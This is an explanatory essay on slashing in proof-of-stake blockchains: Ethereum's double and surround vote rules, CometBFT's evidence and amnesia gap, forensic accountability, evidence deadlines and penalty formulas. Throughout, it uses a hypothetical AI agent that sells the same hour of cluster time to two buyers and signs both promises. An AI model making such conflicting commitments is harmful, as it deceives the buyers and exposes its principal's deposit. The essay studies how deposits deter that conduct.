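# Slashing for double-signing in proof-of-stake blockchains as a model for penalizing AI agents that make conflicting commitments

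## Equivocation, bonded stake and slashing

Slashing is the automatic destruction of money that a participant in a blockchain network has locked up as security for good conduct. A blockchain is a ledger of transactions that many computers copy and extend together. In proof-of-stake blockchains, such as Ethereum and the networks of the Cosmos family, people lock up money to earn the right to help extend the ledger. If one of them signs two messages that contradict each other, anyone who holds both can submit them to the network, whose software then destroys some or all of the signer's locked-up money without a ruling from a court or company. AI agents that make promises to strangers raise a similar problem of trust, and slashing is one possible solution.

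### Signatures, votes and finality

A digital signature depends on a pair of keys, which are large numbers. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. The signer uses the private key to produce a short string that is attached to the message. Anyone can check that string against the public key, even years later, but nobody without the private key can feasibly produce it. The signer therefore can't disown the message later without claiming that someone stole the key.

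Blockchains group transactions into blocks. Each block refers to the one before it, its parent, so a block fixes the whole history leading up to it. Sometimes two blocks have the same parent, because messages travelled slowly or because someone is cheating. The ledger then forks into two histories, in which the same coin can go to different people, and the network needs a way to choose one.

In proof of stake, validators vote to settle which block comes next. *Tendermint* (Kwon, 2014) described the version that Cosmos later built on, in which validators lock up coins, called their stake, and sign votes. Each validator's voting power equals the number of coins it has locked. An Ethereum validator votes once every 6.4 minutes on average, according to the *Technical Overview* in eth2book, an online textbook by Benjamin Edgington.

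Once a block has enough votes, it is final, and no one can reverse it unless a large share of validators provably break the rules. Kwon set the threshold at two thirds of the voting power. *Casper the Friendly Finality Gadget* (Buterin and Griffith, 2017), the design behind Ethereum's finality, uses the same fraction in two steps. First, validators holding two thirds of the stake vote to link one checkpoint block to a later one. The later checkpoint then becomes final when a second such vote links it to the checkpoint directly after it.

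The two-thirds threshold explains why contradiction is the offence to punish. If two rival blocks at the same height each gather votes from two thirds of the stake, the votes add up to four thirds of the total, so validators with at least one third of the stake must have signed both. A split in final history therefore always leaves signatures that prove some validators double-signed.

### One hour, two buyers

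This offence is called equivocation, which Ruffing, Kate and Schröder define in *Liar, Liar, Coins on Fire!* as making conflicting statements to others in a distributed protocol. *On the (Limited) Power of Non-Equivocation*, by Clement, Junqueira and colleagues, gives nearly the same definition. In ordinary English the word suggests vagueness, but here both statements can be clear.

Equivocation can happen without a blockchain. An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that pursues a task over many steps and takes actions such as sending messages, making bookings and paying bills without a person approving each one. Its principal is the person or organization it acts for. Suppose a firm owns a computing cluster and has an agent sell time on it. On Tuesday the agent sells a laboratory exclusive use of the cluster from 14:00 to 15:00 on Thursday and signs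 a promise to provide it. Later that day a film studio asks for the same hour, and the agent signs a promise to the studio too.

Each buyer now holds a genuinely signed message that looks unobjectionable on its own. If the two buyers compare messages, they can prove the double sale to anyone. Ruffing and colleagues describe this general method for exposing equivocation, in which recipients exchange the signed messages they received. The researchers also tie each statement to a context, a label within which a signer may make only one statement. For a validator the context might be a block height, and for the agent it is this cluster and this hour. Without such a label, the two promises are merely different, as they would be if the studio had bought Friday.

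### Nothing at stake

The first proof-of-stake currency, PPCoin, appeared in 2012 as an alternative to proof of work, the method Bitcoin uses. In proof of work, participants called miners use hardware to compete to solve a computational puzzle, and the winner adds the next block. In PPCoin, each coin instead had some chance per second of winning its owner the right to create a block. PPCoin had no penalty for backing two histories at once.

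In *Slasher*, Vitalik Buterin (2014), Ethereum's lead founder, described an attack in which a buyer pays a merchant, waits for the payment to enter a block, and collects the goods. The buyer then creates a rival block, on the same parent, that sends the same coins back to the buyer. If the rival branch outgrows the original, it cancels the payment. A Bitcoin miner has to choose between the branches, because a machine can work on only one at a time. A coin holder, however, owns the same coins on both branches and can extend both at almost no cost. This creates the nothing-at-stake problem, in which extending both branches pays better than extending one if the attack has even a slight chance of success.

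Coin holders have a reason to refuse a bribe to join an attack, since a successful one damages the currency they own. Buterin granted that large holders had this motive but thought small ones would ignore it. Later in the year, *Proof of Stake* (Buterin, 2014) calculated how large the bribes would need to be. In its example, each of 1,000 holders has a 1% chance of casting the decisive vote in an attack that would make the coin worthless. Each holder's expected loss from joining is 1% of their holdings, so a bribe of that size is enough. For a distribution of coins like Ethereum's at launch, the total bribe was between 0.3% and 8.6% of the stake.

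*Blockchain Without Waste* (Saleh, 2020) treats the problem as less severe. In its formal economic model, proof of stake reaches consensus if validators' rewards are modest enough, because validators also hold the currency and persistent forks hurt them. The two results may be compatible, since Buterin's figures concern what an attacker pays holders, while Saleh's condition concerns what the protocol pays validators. Either way, Saleh's mechanism has no obvious counterpart in the cluster example, because the agent does not own a share of its buyers' businesses. It can sign a second promise as easily as a validator can cast a second vote, and somebody else bears the loss.

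### From lost rewards to lost deposits

Buterin's January 2014 proposal, Slasher, made each branch of the ledger accept evidence about the other. Simply banning miners from backing two branches would not have worked for PPCoin, because it chose block creators by a separate lottery on each branch. A miner with 0.1% of the coins would win on both only 0.0001% of the time, and could then withhold one of the two blocks and still keep 99.9% of the benefit of backing both branches. Slasher therefore assigned the right to sign each block about 2,000 blocks in advance, so that whoever held the right on one branch also held it on the other and had to choose between them.

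The signer earned a reward, but the protocol held it back for about another 1,000 blocks, a little over eight hours at the intended pace of one block every 30 seconds. Anyone who found two signatures by the same signer on different blocks at the same height could publish the pair before then. The protocol would then pay 33% of the signer's reward to the informer and destroy the rest.

The January version of Slasher put only the signer's reward at risk, though people often remember it as the origin of the forfeitable deposit, and Buterin's own November post calls it a deposit-based algorithm. A cheat who was caught ended up roughly where someone who had never signed would be. Several people came up with the deposit over the following months. Zamfir (2016), an Ethereum researcher, recalls in *The History of Casper* being won over to deposits in a late-night conversation in September 2014, and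 credits Jae Kwon, Dominic Williams and Nick Williamson with finding the idea independently. The idea of punishing double-signers was older. Mizrahi (2014), in *Proof-of-Stake branch?*, recalled suggesting it when PPCoin came out.

Zamfir also explained how a deposit increases the penalty for cheating. If the reward X is interest on a deposit at rate r, the deposit is X/r. At 5% a year, a validator who cheats loses twenty times the annual reward instead of forgoing a single payment. Buterin (2014), in *Slasher Ghost, and Other Developments in Proof of Stake*, considered slashing a large deposit along with the reward, but noted that a lot of money would then depend on a single private key. An agent's deposit would carry the same risk, since a thief who copied the agent's key could sign conflicting commitments and cause the deposit to be burned.

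Proof of work has no equivalent penalty. It discourages double voting because a miner who backs two branches must split their machines between them, but it cannot take anything from a miner who attacks, because no protocol can destroy hardware. Kwon noted that the wear on that hardware during an attack might be small compared with the electricity bill. The nearest thing to a punishment is for the whole community to change the puzzle, which would make every specialized mining machine useless. Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2024), in *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*, call this kind of response "scorched earth" because honest miners lose their machines along with the attacker. Stake is recorded on the ledger, so software can remove one participant's money without touching anyone else's.

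### A conflict rule, evidence and locked money

Kwon's 2014 draft already described the whole mechanism. A validator's coins stay locked until a fixed period after it asks to leave. If the validator signs two conflicting votes, anyone holding both signatures can build a short evidence transaction, which destroys the coins once it enters the ledger.

The first component is the conflict rule, a test for whether signed messages contradict each other. It has to be narrow enough for a program to apply. One rule in Casper forbids a validator from casting two different votes for the same checkpoint height. A similarly short rule could forbid the cluster agent from promising different buyers exclusive use of the same cluster for the same hour.

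Slashing also requires evidence that anyone can check. Buterin and Griffith dropped two conditions from earlier versions of Casper so that a violation would no longer depend on the state of the chain. Two signed votes and a public key are enough as proof, and the checker need not trust the accuser or know what else was happening on the network. Casper, like Slasher, pays a finder's fee to encourage people to report violations.

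Finally, the stake must stay locked until the evidence arrives. Once a validator has withdrawn its stake, it can sign conflicting versions of the chain's history without penalty, and Buterin expected a black market in old private keys. Locking stake up forever would prevent this, but Buterin thought it would turn the original validators into a permanent nobility. The usual compromise is a withdrawal delay, which the Casper paper put at roughly four months. For the cluster, the deposit would have to stay locked at least until the laboratory and the studio had both arrived on Thursday, found the machine double-booked, and had time to submit the promises they had received.

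Budish and colleagues also require that, after the proof arrives, honest participants can still agree on a new state of the ledger in which the penalty has been applied. This is hard when the culprits make up a large share of the voters.

An offender's coins can be frozen instead of destroyed. *Slashing is Not Required to Solve Nothing-at-Stake*, a post on the forum of the blockchain project Celestia, compares slashing with freezing the offender's coins while everyone else's holdings grow. Destroying 1/32 of a small validator's coins leaves it with 31/32 of its former share of the total. Freezing the coins until other holdings have grown by about 3% leaves it with the same share. This equivalence assumes that the currency's total value is fixed and that new coins are issued steadily. At the issuance rates then common, a freeze would have had to last months, or a year or more, to match slashing.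 Freezing still needs all three components. A deposit held in ordinary money would lose only interest while frozen, so freezing looks like a much weaker threat for most agents.

### What "self-enforcing" would mean

*A theory of self-enforcing agreements* (Telser, 1987) describes agreements that last only while each party expects to do better by continuing than by ending them. The parties judge violations for themselves, and the only remedy is to stop dealing, so the value of future trade keeps them honest. Losing future trade is a weak deterrent for an agent that may sell to a given buyer only once, or come back next week under a new key.

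A deposit substitutes a sum already locked up for the trade that might have followed. With a deposit behind it, an agent's commitment would be self-enforcing if its maker does best to keep it because breaking it triggers a loss that no one has to decide to impose. Write *g* for the gain from signing the second promise, *D* for the money forfeited, and *p* for the probability that both promises reach the ledger before the deposit unlocks. Refusing the film studio is then the better course when

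*p* × *D* > *g*.

Somebody must still notice the conflict and submit it, but nobody has discretion to weigh excuses, so a software fault draws the same penalty as fraud. The inequality also relies on the loss reaching whoever controls the signing. This is less obvious for an agent than for a validator, because the deposit behind an agent will often be its principal's money.

### Contradictory promises and broken ones

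The agent that sold one hour twice made contradictory promises. If it instead sells the hour only to the laboratory, and the cluster is switched off on Thursday, the laboratory loses just as much, but there is only one signed message and no other message that contradicts it. Proving the breach would require evidence that the machine was down at 14:00, which comparing signatures cannot provide.

An agent can also make conflicting promises without leaving anyone worse off. If it signs both promises and the studio then cancels, the laboratory gets its hour, but the agent still forfeits its deposit because signing both completed the contradiction.

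Ethereum penalizes equivocation much more heavily than a validator's failure to do its job. In eth2book's *Slashing*, Edgington observes that every slashable act on the network is a form of equivocation, and that normally working software never commits one. According to Ethereum's documentation page *Proof-of-stake rewards and penalties*, missing the main parts of a vote costs as much as casting them would have earned, and missing a turn to propose a block costs only the lost income. The difference is justified because a signer can avoid contradicting itself by keeping a record of what it has signed, regardless of what happens elsewhere, whereas keeping a promise may depend on a power supply or somebody else's network.

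Ethereum's software can also detect a missing vote, because validators' votes belong on the ledger. The cluster's buyers can't use a ledger this way to check whether a laboratory got its hour of computing. A person or a measuring device would have to report it, and the buyer would have to trust that the report was honest.

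## The rules that make two signatures contradictory

A network can punish contradictions automatically only if every computer on it gets the same result when checking the same pair of messages. *Too Late to Slash* (Chung and Liu-Zhang, 2026) models slashing as three procedures, which produce evidence, check it, and reduce the offender's balance. The check is deterministic, meaning that the same evidence always gets the same result, no matter who runs the check. Ethereum and the Cosmos networks achieve this mainly by comparing a few fields in the signed messages, but they compare different fields, and the Cosmos rule misses one offence that can split the ledger.

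### Ethereum's three offences

Ethereum divides time into slots of 12 seconds and groups 32 slots into an epoch. In each slot one validator may propose a block, and in each epoch every validator casts one vote. In that vote, the validator names the block it considers the newest, called the head, and proposes a link between two checkpoints, the source and the target. The source is a checkpoint that earlier votes from two thirds of the stake have "justified", Casper's term for the step before finality. The target is normally the checkpoint of the current epoch.

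A validator commits a slashable offence if it signs any of the following:

- two different blocks for the same slot;
- two different votes with the same target epoch, known as a double vote;
- two votes of which one surrounds the other, so that source 1 is earlier than source 2 and target 2 is earlier than target 1.

The test for votes takes two lines of code in Ethereum's specification, which eth2book's *Part 3* reprints with commentary. With *s* for the source epoch and *t* for the target epoch, a pair of votes is slashable if

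vote 1 ≠ vote 2 and *t*₁ = *t*₂, or *s*₁ < *s*₂ and *t*₂ < *t*₁.

Suppose a validator signs one vote from epoch 10 to epoch 15 and another from epoch 12 to epoch 13. The first vote surrounds the second, because 10 is less than 12 and 13 is less than 15. The validator therefore loses stake, even though the targets differ and this is not a double vote. Both inequalities must be strict. Votes from 10 to 13 and from 12 to 15 are legal because they only overlap, as are votes from 10 to 15 and from 10 to 13, because they share a source.

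The order in which the validator signed the two votes doesn't matter. The accuser, however, has to list the surrounding vote first, because the software checks only whether the first vote listed surrounds the second.

The double-vote rule also applies to two votes with the same source and target but different heads, because the software compares whole votes and treats these as different votes for one target. Sources and targets belong to Casper, the part of Ethereum that makes blocks final. Heads and block proposals belong to LMD GHOST, which picks the newest block from moment to moment. According to eth2book, punishing contradictory heads and proposals has no direct connection with finality. Ethereum's designers already had slashing for Casper and extended it to discourage validators from backing several branches at once.

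### Counting the guilty

Counting validators makes the earlier one-third figure exact. Take 3*f* + 1 equal validators, where *f* is the largest number of faulty ones the network can tolerate. A quorum, the number of votes needed for a decision, is 2*f* + 1, the smallest whole number above two thirds. Two quorums contain 4*f* + 2 signatures between them. Only 3*f* + 1 validators exist to provide them, so at least

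(4*f* + 2) − (3*f* + 1) = *f* + 1

validators signed for both sides. With 100 validators, *f* is 33, a quorum is 67, and any two quorums share at least 34 members.

This guarantee is called accountable safety. *Bitcoin Staking* (Dong, Tse and colleagues, 2024) defines it by two requirements. After a split in final history, anyone can build a proof that identifies a fixed number of dishonest validators, and the proof never identifies an honest one. The counting argument meets both requirements if no honest validator would sign for both sides. The argument therefore works only if the conflict rule forbids every pair of messages that could produce two final histories.

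Casper needs the surround rule because validators can finalize conflicting checkpoints without breaking the double-vote rule. Suppose the checkpoint at epoch 10 is justified and the ledger then splits into an east and a west branch. On the east branch, votes link 10 to 12 and then 12 to 13. Checkpoint 12 becomes final because 13 comes directly after it. On the west branch, votes link 10 straight to 15, which Casper allows, and then 15 to 16, which makes checkpoint 15 final. The two final checkpoints are on different branches, but no validator has voted twice for the same target epoch, because the east targets are 12 and 13 and the west targets are 15 and 16.

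Validators holding two thirds of the stake signed the link from 12 to 13, and validators holding two thirds signed the link from 10 to 15, so those who signed both hold at least a third. Each of them broke the surround rule, because the link from 10 to 15 surrounds the link from 12 to 13.

The attackers can't avoid this by choosing other epochs. To finalize anything beyond 13, the west branch must pass epochs 12 and 13. If it stops at either, it needs a second set of votes for a target epoch that the east branch has already used. If it jumps over both, one of its links runs from before 12 to after 13 and surrounds the east link. Buterin and Griffith prove accountable safety by showing that every attack falls into one of these cases.

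This is also why a checkpoint becomes final only through a link to the checkpoint directly after it. If a link from 12 to 14 could finalize 12, the west branch could use links from 10 to 13, 13 to 15, and 15 to 16. None of those links shares a target with the east links or surrounds one, so two histories would become final without a slashable vote. According to *Combining GHOST and Casper* (2020), which describes how Ethereum joined its two voting systems, researchers have also checked Casper's safety proof in the proof assistant Coq.

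A strict conflict rule could also leave honest validators with no legal vote. Buterin and Griffith show that this can't happen as long as two thirds of the stake follows the protocol and the network keeps producing blocks. Validators can then take the latest justified checkpoint as their source and choose a target later than any that anyone has voted for. The new target rules out a double vote, and a surround vote is impossible because no honest validator has previously used a later source.

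### One vote per round in CometBFT

Cosmos networks run CometBFT, the successor to the software that first implemented Kwon's Tendermint design. Validators settle one block at each height, which may take several numbered rounds. In each round a proposer suggests a block, and the validators send prevotes for the block they would support. A validator that sees prevotes for one block from more than two thirds of the voting power sends a precommit for it. Precommits from more than two thirds of the voting power make the block final. A validator can also vote "nil", for no block, for example when the proposal arrives too late.

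Under Cosmos' current specification, two votes prove an offence if they have the same validator address, height, round and vote type but different block identifiers. The validator must have belonged to the validator set at that height, and both signatures must be valid for that chain. A vote for a block conflicts with a vote for nil, just as votes for two different blocks conflict. A prevote for a block and a precommit for nil do not conflict because their types differ, and precommits for different blocks in rounds 3 and 5 do not conflict because their rounds differ. CometBFT compares only the block identifiers, so signing the same choice twice with different timestamps is not an offence.

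CometBFT does not collect evidence of conflicting proposals, although Ethereum slashes for them. Josef Widder, who works on consensus software with Informal Systems, defends the omission in *Accountability and Incentives for Consensus*, arguing that a double proposal can't split the ledger unless validators also cast conflicting votes. Proposals are also large, and software often sends them in pieces, so two of them would be hard to package as short, self-contained evidence.

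Another kind of evidence protects light clients, programs such as phone wallets that check block headers and validators' signatures without running every transaction. Tendermint's design decision record *ADR 056* (2020) describes a hypothetical case in which dishonest validators buy groceries. They show the grocer's phone a forged header, signed with their real keys, for a block containing a payment that isn't on the real ledger.

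The phone can expose the forgery by asking other nodes for the header at the same height. If one of them returns a different valid header, the phone sends that node the forged one, along with the last height at which the two histories agreed. The node checks that the forged header differs from its own and has enough signatures to have fooled the phone. Anyone checking this evidence needs a copy of the ledger as well as the two messages and a public key.

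The specification distinguishes three ways to produce the forgery. In a lunatic attack, the header describes a state that the ledger's rules could not have produced. Honest validators never vote for an invalid state, so the signatures identify who is at fault. If the header is valid, the attackers either double-voted within a round or carried out an amnesia attack.

### Amnesia

The counting argument shows that two blocks cannot become final in the same round unless validators double-vote. CometBFT uses locks to prevent two blocks from becoming final in different rounds. A validator that precommits a block locks on it, and may later prevote for a different block only if that block has won prevotes from more than two thirds of the voting power in a round no older than the lock. *SoK*, a survey of research on Tendermint (Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi, 2026), gives the example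 of a validator locked on block A in round 3, which may switch to block B if B won enough prevotes in round 5, but not if it did so only in round 2. Switching without this justification is called amnesia because the validator acts as if it had forgotten its lock.

A ledger can split even if no validator signs two votes of the same type in the same round. Suppose four validators have equal voting power and three votes make a quorum. W and X are honest, while Y and Z are dishonest. In round 3, W, Y and Z precommit for block A. W sees all three precommits and treats A as final, but network delays keep them from X. Rounds 4 and 5 pass without a decision. In round 6, Y proposes block B. X has no lock, so it prevotes and precommits for B along with Y and Z, then treats B as final.

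Y's precommit for A in round 3 and its prevote for B in round 6 don't prove misconduct on their own, because an honest validator would have signed the same pair if B had won enough prevotes in round 5. To convict Y, an investigator would also have to prove that B did not win them, and Y's own signatures don't show what the other validators did.

CometBFT's documentation therefore states that amnesia "is not punished within the protocol". If enough validators commit it together and split the ledger, people have to work outside the network to collect the votes from all the validators and identify who misbehaved. Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi describe the same treatment in November 2026, and they list how to trace every amnesia attack to the validators responsible as one of the field's open questions.

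Tendermint's developers built a remedy and then withdrew it. Under the scheme described in ADR 056, a validator that had voted for different blocks in two rounds would get a trial period in which to publish the prevotes that justified the switch. If it published nothing by the deadline, the network would treat it as guilty. The developers decided that the scheme needed more review and settled for detection. The grocer's phone rejects the forged header and the ledger records the attack, but the network doesn't identify or punish the attackers, so they can try the same attack on the hairdresser.

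The trial period would have made the evidence much weaker, because an honest validator could be convicted for failing to answer if it had lost its old messages or its reply arrived late. Convicting a validator of a double vote doesn't depend on its reply, since the two signatures are enough.

The gap in the rule is well defined. Widder reports that formal verification has covered attacks in which between one third and two thirds of the validators are faulty, and that every resulting split in Tendermint involves double voting or amnesia. He also says his team has found a way to make amnesia provable by adding about one round number to each vote, with no extra steps or loss of speed.

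Each Casper vote includes the number of its source, the earlier checkpoint on which it relies. If a validator signs a vote from 12 to 13 and then one from 10 to 15, the source numbers show that it fell back on an older checkpoint than one it had already accepted. Tendermint's prevotes don't include such a number, so Y can claim to have relied on votes that nobody else kept.

Dong and colleagues close the gap without changing the votes. After the ordinary protocol has settled on a block, each validator signs one more message for that height, and the block becomes final only when more than two thirds of the stake has signed. Two final blocks at one height therefore require more than a third of the stake to have signed two blocks with the same height as their context, however the attackers caused the split. This adds a round of signing to every block. The researchers needed this uniform offence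 because their penalty, described in a later section, works only on two statements in the same context, and neither amnesia nor a surround vote has that form.

### How many culprits, and from whose records

*BFT Protocol Forensics* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) examines what investigators can prove after a split in several well-known consensus protocols. Each protocol has 3*t* + 1 participants, can tolerate *t* faulty ones, and is described by three numbers, (*m*, *k*, *d*). If at most *m* participants are faulty, the message logs of *k* honest participants are enough to prove at least *d* others guilty. The strongest possible result is (2*t*, 1, *t* + 1). In a group of 100, this means that even with 66 faulty participants, one honest participant's log is enough to prove at least 34 of them guilty.

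The protocols differ widely. The table gives results for a group of 100 under PBFT (a classic protocol that predates blockchains), three variants of the newer HotStuff, and the Algorand blockchain's protocol.

| Protocol variant | Honest logs needed | Culprits proved guilty |
|---|---|---|
| PBFT with every message signed | 1 | 34 |
| PBFT with votes authenticated by shared secrets | no number is enough | 0 |
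| HotStuff, vote includes the round number of its justification | 1 | 34 |
| HotStuff, vote includes a hash of its justification | 34 | 34 |
| HotStuff, vote includes neither | all of them | at most 1 |
| Algorand | no number is enough | 0 |

The HotStuff variants are equally safe and equally fast in normal use, and differ in one field of the vote message. HotStuff has locks much like Tendermint's, so a split across two rounds again requires participants to abandon a lock. If each vote includes the round number of the earlier decision that justified it, investigators can see that someone who locked in round 3 later relied on a decision from round 2. If the vote includes only a hash, a short fingerprint of the justifying message, they also need to find a message that matches it. One honest log may not contain both the vote and the message, but any 34 honest logs together will. If the vote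 includes neither, the culprits can hide the messages that would show when the first improper switch happened, and investigators can't tell the culprits from honest participants who switched later for good reasons.

PBFT loses the property when participants authenticate their votes not with signatures but with codes computed from a secret that sender and recipient share. The recipient knows the sender made the code, because no one else has the secret, but can't prove this to an outsider, because the recipient could have made the same code. Sheng and colleagues prove that the property is lost by constructing two attacks that have different culprits but leave identical logs. Any method of convicting the culprits from the logs in one case would convict innocent participants in the other.

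A signature scheme can cause a similar loss if it merges many votes into one compact signature without recording who contributed. Sheng and colleagues replace such signatures with ones that list their signers, which makes messages larger.

Algorand can't identify the attackers because the attack requires no false statements. Faulty participants send their votes to some people and withhold them from others, who then change their own votes as the protocol requires. Nobody can distinguish a participant that withheld a vote from a recipient that lies about not getting it. Cosmos' *Fork accountability* reaches the same conclusion about validators that stall the chain by staying silent, since they can always claim that the messages they should have answered never arrived.

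Accountability also has limits that no message format can remove. Some protocols assume that messages always arrive within a known time, which lets them tolerate *t* faults among only 2*t* + 1 participants. Sheng and colleagues prove that such a protocol can never guarantee proof against more than one culprit. This is probably because two quorums may share only one member, as two quorums of 51 can in a group of 101. A network that tolerates nearly half its members being faulty therefore loses most of its ability to identify them afterwards.

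Designers can also aim for accountability from the start. Gramoli (2025) recalls in *Now Is The Time For Deterrence* that Polygraph, which he and two colleagues developed from 2019, gives undeniable proof of which participants caused a disagreement. Sheng and colleagues report that its communication grows with the fourth power of the number of participants, so doubling the group multiplies it by sixteen. They get their own results for signed PBFT and HotStuff without that much communication, partly because they let an investigator gather logs from other participants, whereas Polygraph requires that the two who disagree be able to find the culprits themselves.

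### What an honest signer has to remember

A validator can avoid double-signing by keeping a very small record. A signer that follows CometBFT's documentation stores the height, round and type of the last message it signed. It may sign a new vote at a later height, in a later round of the same height, or at the next step of the same round. After sending a prevote, it can sign only a precommit in that round, and after sending the precommit, it can sign nothing more in that round.

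To avoid signing contradictory votes, an Ethereum validator needs to record only the latest source epoch and the latest target epoch it has signed. It then signs a new vote only if the source is no earlier than the recorded one and the target is later. This rules out a double vote, which would repeat a target, and a surround vote, which would need an earlier source or an earlier target. For example, a validator with 12 and 13 on record will refuse a vote from 10 to 15 because the source is earlier than 12. The test also blocks some legal votes, but skipping a vote costs the validator only a little income. For block proposals, the validator can record the last slot in which it signed a block and sign only for later slots.

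The validator can follow these rules without help from the network. The protection fails if the validator loses its record of what it has signed, or if two machines use the same key and keep separate records. The agent selling cluster time could keep a similar record, a calendar of hours already promised, if each promise stated the cluster and the hour in a fixed format.

This protection doesn't cover amnesia. A validator has to know how the others voted to tell whether it may abandon a lock, and according to CometBFT's documentation, a signer can't easily prevent the fault on its own. The signer's record doesn't include those votes, and an investigator lacks them afterwards too.

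An honest validator is safe from false accusation because nobody can sign in its name without its private key. Ethereum and CometBFT include a network identifier in the data that validators sign, so nobody can pair votes from different networks to show a contradiction. Ethereum does not check whether the accused validator was assigned to vote at the time.

The double-vote test gives the same result whether the two blocks contain ordinary payments or a theft. A validator that casts only one vote, for a block containing a theft, has not double-voted. *Fork accountability* describes an attack by more than two thirds of the voting power in which some of the conspirators abandon their locks. The others never locked on the first block, so they can help finalize the rival block without breaking the voting rules. The evidence does not implicate them, even though the attack needed their votes.

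The software can't distinguish accidental double-signing from deliberate double-signing, so Widder proposes that it report both. He suggests that the community pardon operators who deserve it after they explain what went wrong.

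## From reported evidence to destroyed stake

A validator that signs two contradictory messages loses no stake until someone puts both signatures together and gets them into a block while the stake is still locked. Suppose an operator has staked 32 ETH (Ethereum's currency) and runs the same validator key on a main machine and a spare. The machines see slightly different versions of the chain, and they sign and broadcast different votes for the same target epoch.

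### Who finds the evidence, and who gets paid

Any computer that listens to the network can catch the contradiction, and one honest detector is enough. The detector has to store what every validator has signed and compare each new vote with that record. Ethereum had over 830,000 validators in October 2023, each voting once per epoch, or nearly 190 million votes a day. To find a double vote, the detector looks for a different vote by the same validator with the same target. Finding a surround vote takes a wider search, because the two votes have different sources and targets. eth2book describes the search as potentially intensive, but says that enough people run detectors out of altruism for reports to appear quickly.

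The detector puts the two votes into a report and sends it around the network. The report has no effect until a proposer includes it in a block. Ethereum's *Electra*, the specification for an upgrade that took effect in 2025, allows one report of conflicting votes per block. That report can name many offenders, because Ethereum merges identical votes from many validators into one message.

The proposer who includes the report earns B/4096, where B is the offender's effective balance, roughly its stake rounded down to a whole number of ETH. The proposer earns 0.0078 ETH for a report that names one 32 ETH validator, and 7.8 ETH for one that names 1,000 of them. The code also allows for a separate discoverer, who would receive seven eighths of the reward, but Ethereum doesn't use this option, so the proposer receives the whole reward.

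Someone who finds two conflicting votes can't get them into a block without showing them to a proposer. The votes carry the offender's signature but nothing that identifies the finder, so the proposer can submit them as its own discovery. *Bringing Slashing to Solana*, a report by the Solana infrastructure company Helius, describes the same problem on that blockchain, where the validator producing the block could copy the proof, leave out the original report, and collect the reward.

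A validator that finds the evidence could avoid this by holding it until its own turn to propose a block. But with 24 million ETH staked, a 32 ETH validator gets a turn about once every 104 days, and somebody else will probably have reported the offence by then. An operator with 1% of the stake gets a turn about every 20 minutes. The reward therefore gives large operators some reason to run detectors and small ones almost none. In the case of the double-sold cluster hour, the buyer who arrives on Thursday and finds the machine taken has a reason to report the agent even without a reward.

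The reward also has to be smaller than the total penalty, or offenders could profit by reporting themselves. In Electra, the first penalty and the reward are both B/4096, so the first penalty moves stake from the offender to the proposer without destroying any. An operator who reports its own validator in a block it proposes recovers the whole first penalty. Under the previous rules, it would have recovered only a sixteenth, because the penalty was 1/32 of the balance and the reward was 1/512. Full recovery of the first penalty is acceptable because the later penalties still apply.

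Cosmos networks rely less on volunteers because CometBFT normally submits evidence itself when it discovers an offence, according to *x/evidence*, Cosmos' documentation for the module that processes reports. The module can also accept more complex evidence directly from users and other blockchains.

### Evidence has to arrive before the money leaves

Cosmos accepts a report only if the offence happened within a set period before the current block. The software then calculates the penalty from the stake the validator had when it committed the offence. Coin holders who backed the validator at that time still lose their share if they have since switched their coins to another validator, or have asked for them back and are still waiting.

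On the Cosmos Hub, the family's original network, that wait was 21 days and the penalty for double-signing was 5% of the stake in August 2025. *Automated Penalty Institutions on Staked Blockchain Networks* (Alston, Bugge and Lehr, 2025), a survey of penalty rules, reports both figures.

Suppose a Hub validator double-signs on day 0 and asks for its stake back on day 1. The coins unlock on day 22. If the network accepts evidence for 21 days, a report that enters a block on day 20 costs the validator 5%. If the maximum age were 7 days, the same report would fail even though the coins were still locked. With a maximum age of 60 days, a report on day 30 would be valid, but the coins would be gone. For an offender who leaves immediately, the penalty works only if

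time to find both messages + time to include the report < the shorter of the maximum age and the withdrawal delay.

Including a report usually takes a few blocks, but it can take much longer if the validators who control the ledger refuse to include it. Helius therefore argues that the delay should be longer than inclusion would take in the worst case, when attackers flood the network with traffic or malicious validators collude. In practice, this means a delay of several days.

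The delay also has to run from the last moment a validator can misuse its key, which may come after it asks to leave. Solana schedules block producers in advance, using a record of who held stake one epoch earlier (a Solana epoch lasts about two days). A validator can therefore deactivate its stake in one epoch, withdraw it at the start of the next, and still have a turn to produce a block. If it then signs two blocks for the same slot, it has no stake left to lose. Helius describes a fix in which stake deactivated in epoch N stays locked until the start of epoch N+3, which would add roughly two to four days to the wait.

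Ethereum sets no separate maximum age for evidence, and a report counts as long as the accused validator's stake remains locked. A validator that leaves voluntarily waits in an exit queue and then for another 256 epochs, about 27 hours. If nobody else is leaving, an offender can therefore escape slashing in little more than a day.

A large group takes much longer to leave, because the queue releases at most 256 ETH per epoch, or 57,600 ETH a day. If validators with a third of 24 million ETH tried to leave together, the last would wait about 139 days, although the first would get out quickly. The queue therefore gives other participants the most time to catch groups large enough to finalize conflicting histories. The Casper paper's four-month delay would have applied to every validator, regardless of group size.

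Once a report succeeds, the software keeps the offender's stake locked for at least 8,192 epochs, about 36 days. According to eth2book, this hold is needed because the second penalty depends on how many other validators are slashed around the same time.

A longer withdrawal delay catches more offenders but makes staking less attractive. Alston and colleagues point out that if people had to wait until the distant future to recover their stake, they would treat it as an entry fee they had already paid, and the threat of losing it would have little effect. In the survey, a fifth of the 54 networks with withdrawal delays released stake within two days, and another fifth took 21 to 28 days.

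The cluster agent's deposit would need a longer evidence period than a validator's. Validators send their votes to the whole network, so a contradiction can be detected within minutes. The agent's promises are private, so if it sold the same hour to two buyers two months ahead, a 21-day limit on evidence would expire long before either buyer suspected anything.

### What Ethereum takes

Ethereum's software makes up to three deductions from the operator with the spare machine. It takes the initial penalty, B/4096, as soon as the report enters a block. The correlation penalty normally comes 18 days later and is approximately

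B × min(1, 3S/T),

where S is the total stake slashed in the 18 days before and after the offender's own slashing, and T is all the stake in use. Throughout the 36-day hold, the software also treats the offender as absent and charges it for every vote it would have cast, even if its machines keep running.

The correlation penalty scales a validator's loss with the danger to the chain. One double-signing validator among hundreds of thousands can't split the chain's final history, so its penalty, its balance multiplied by 3S/T, is almost nothing. When S is a third of T, the share that can cause a split, the penalty is the full balance. *Slashing penalty analysis; EIP-7251* (mike and barnabé, 2023), a post on Ethereum's research forum, treats total loss at one third as the property that any replacement formula has to keep.

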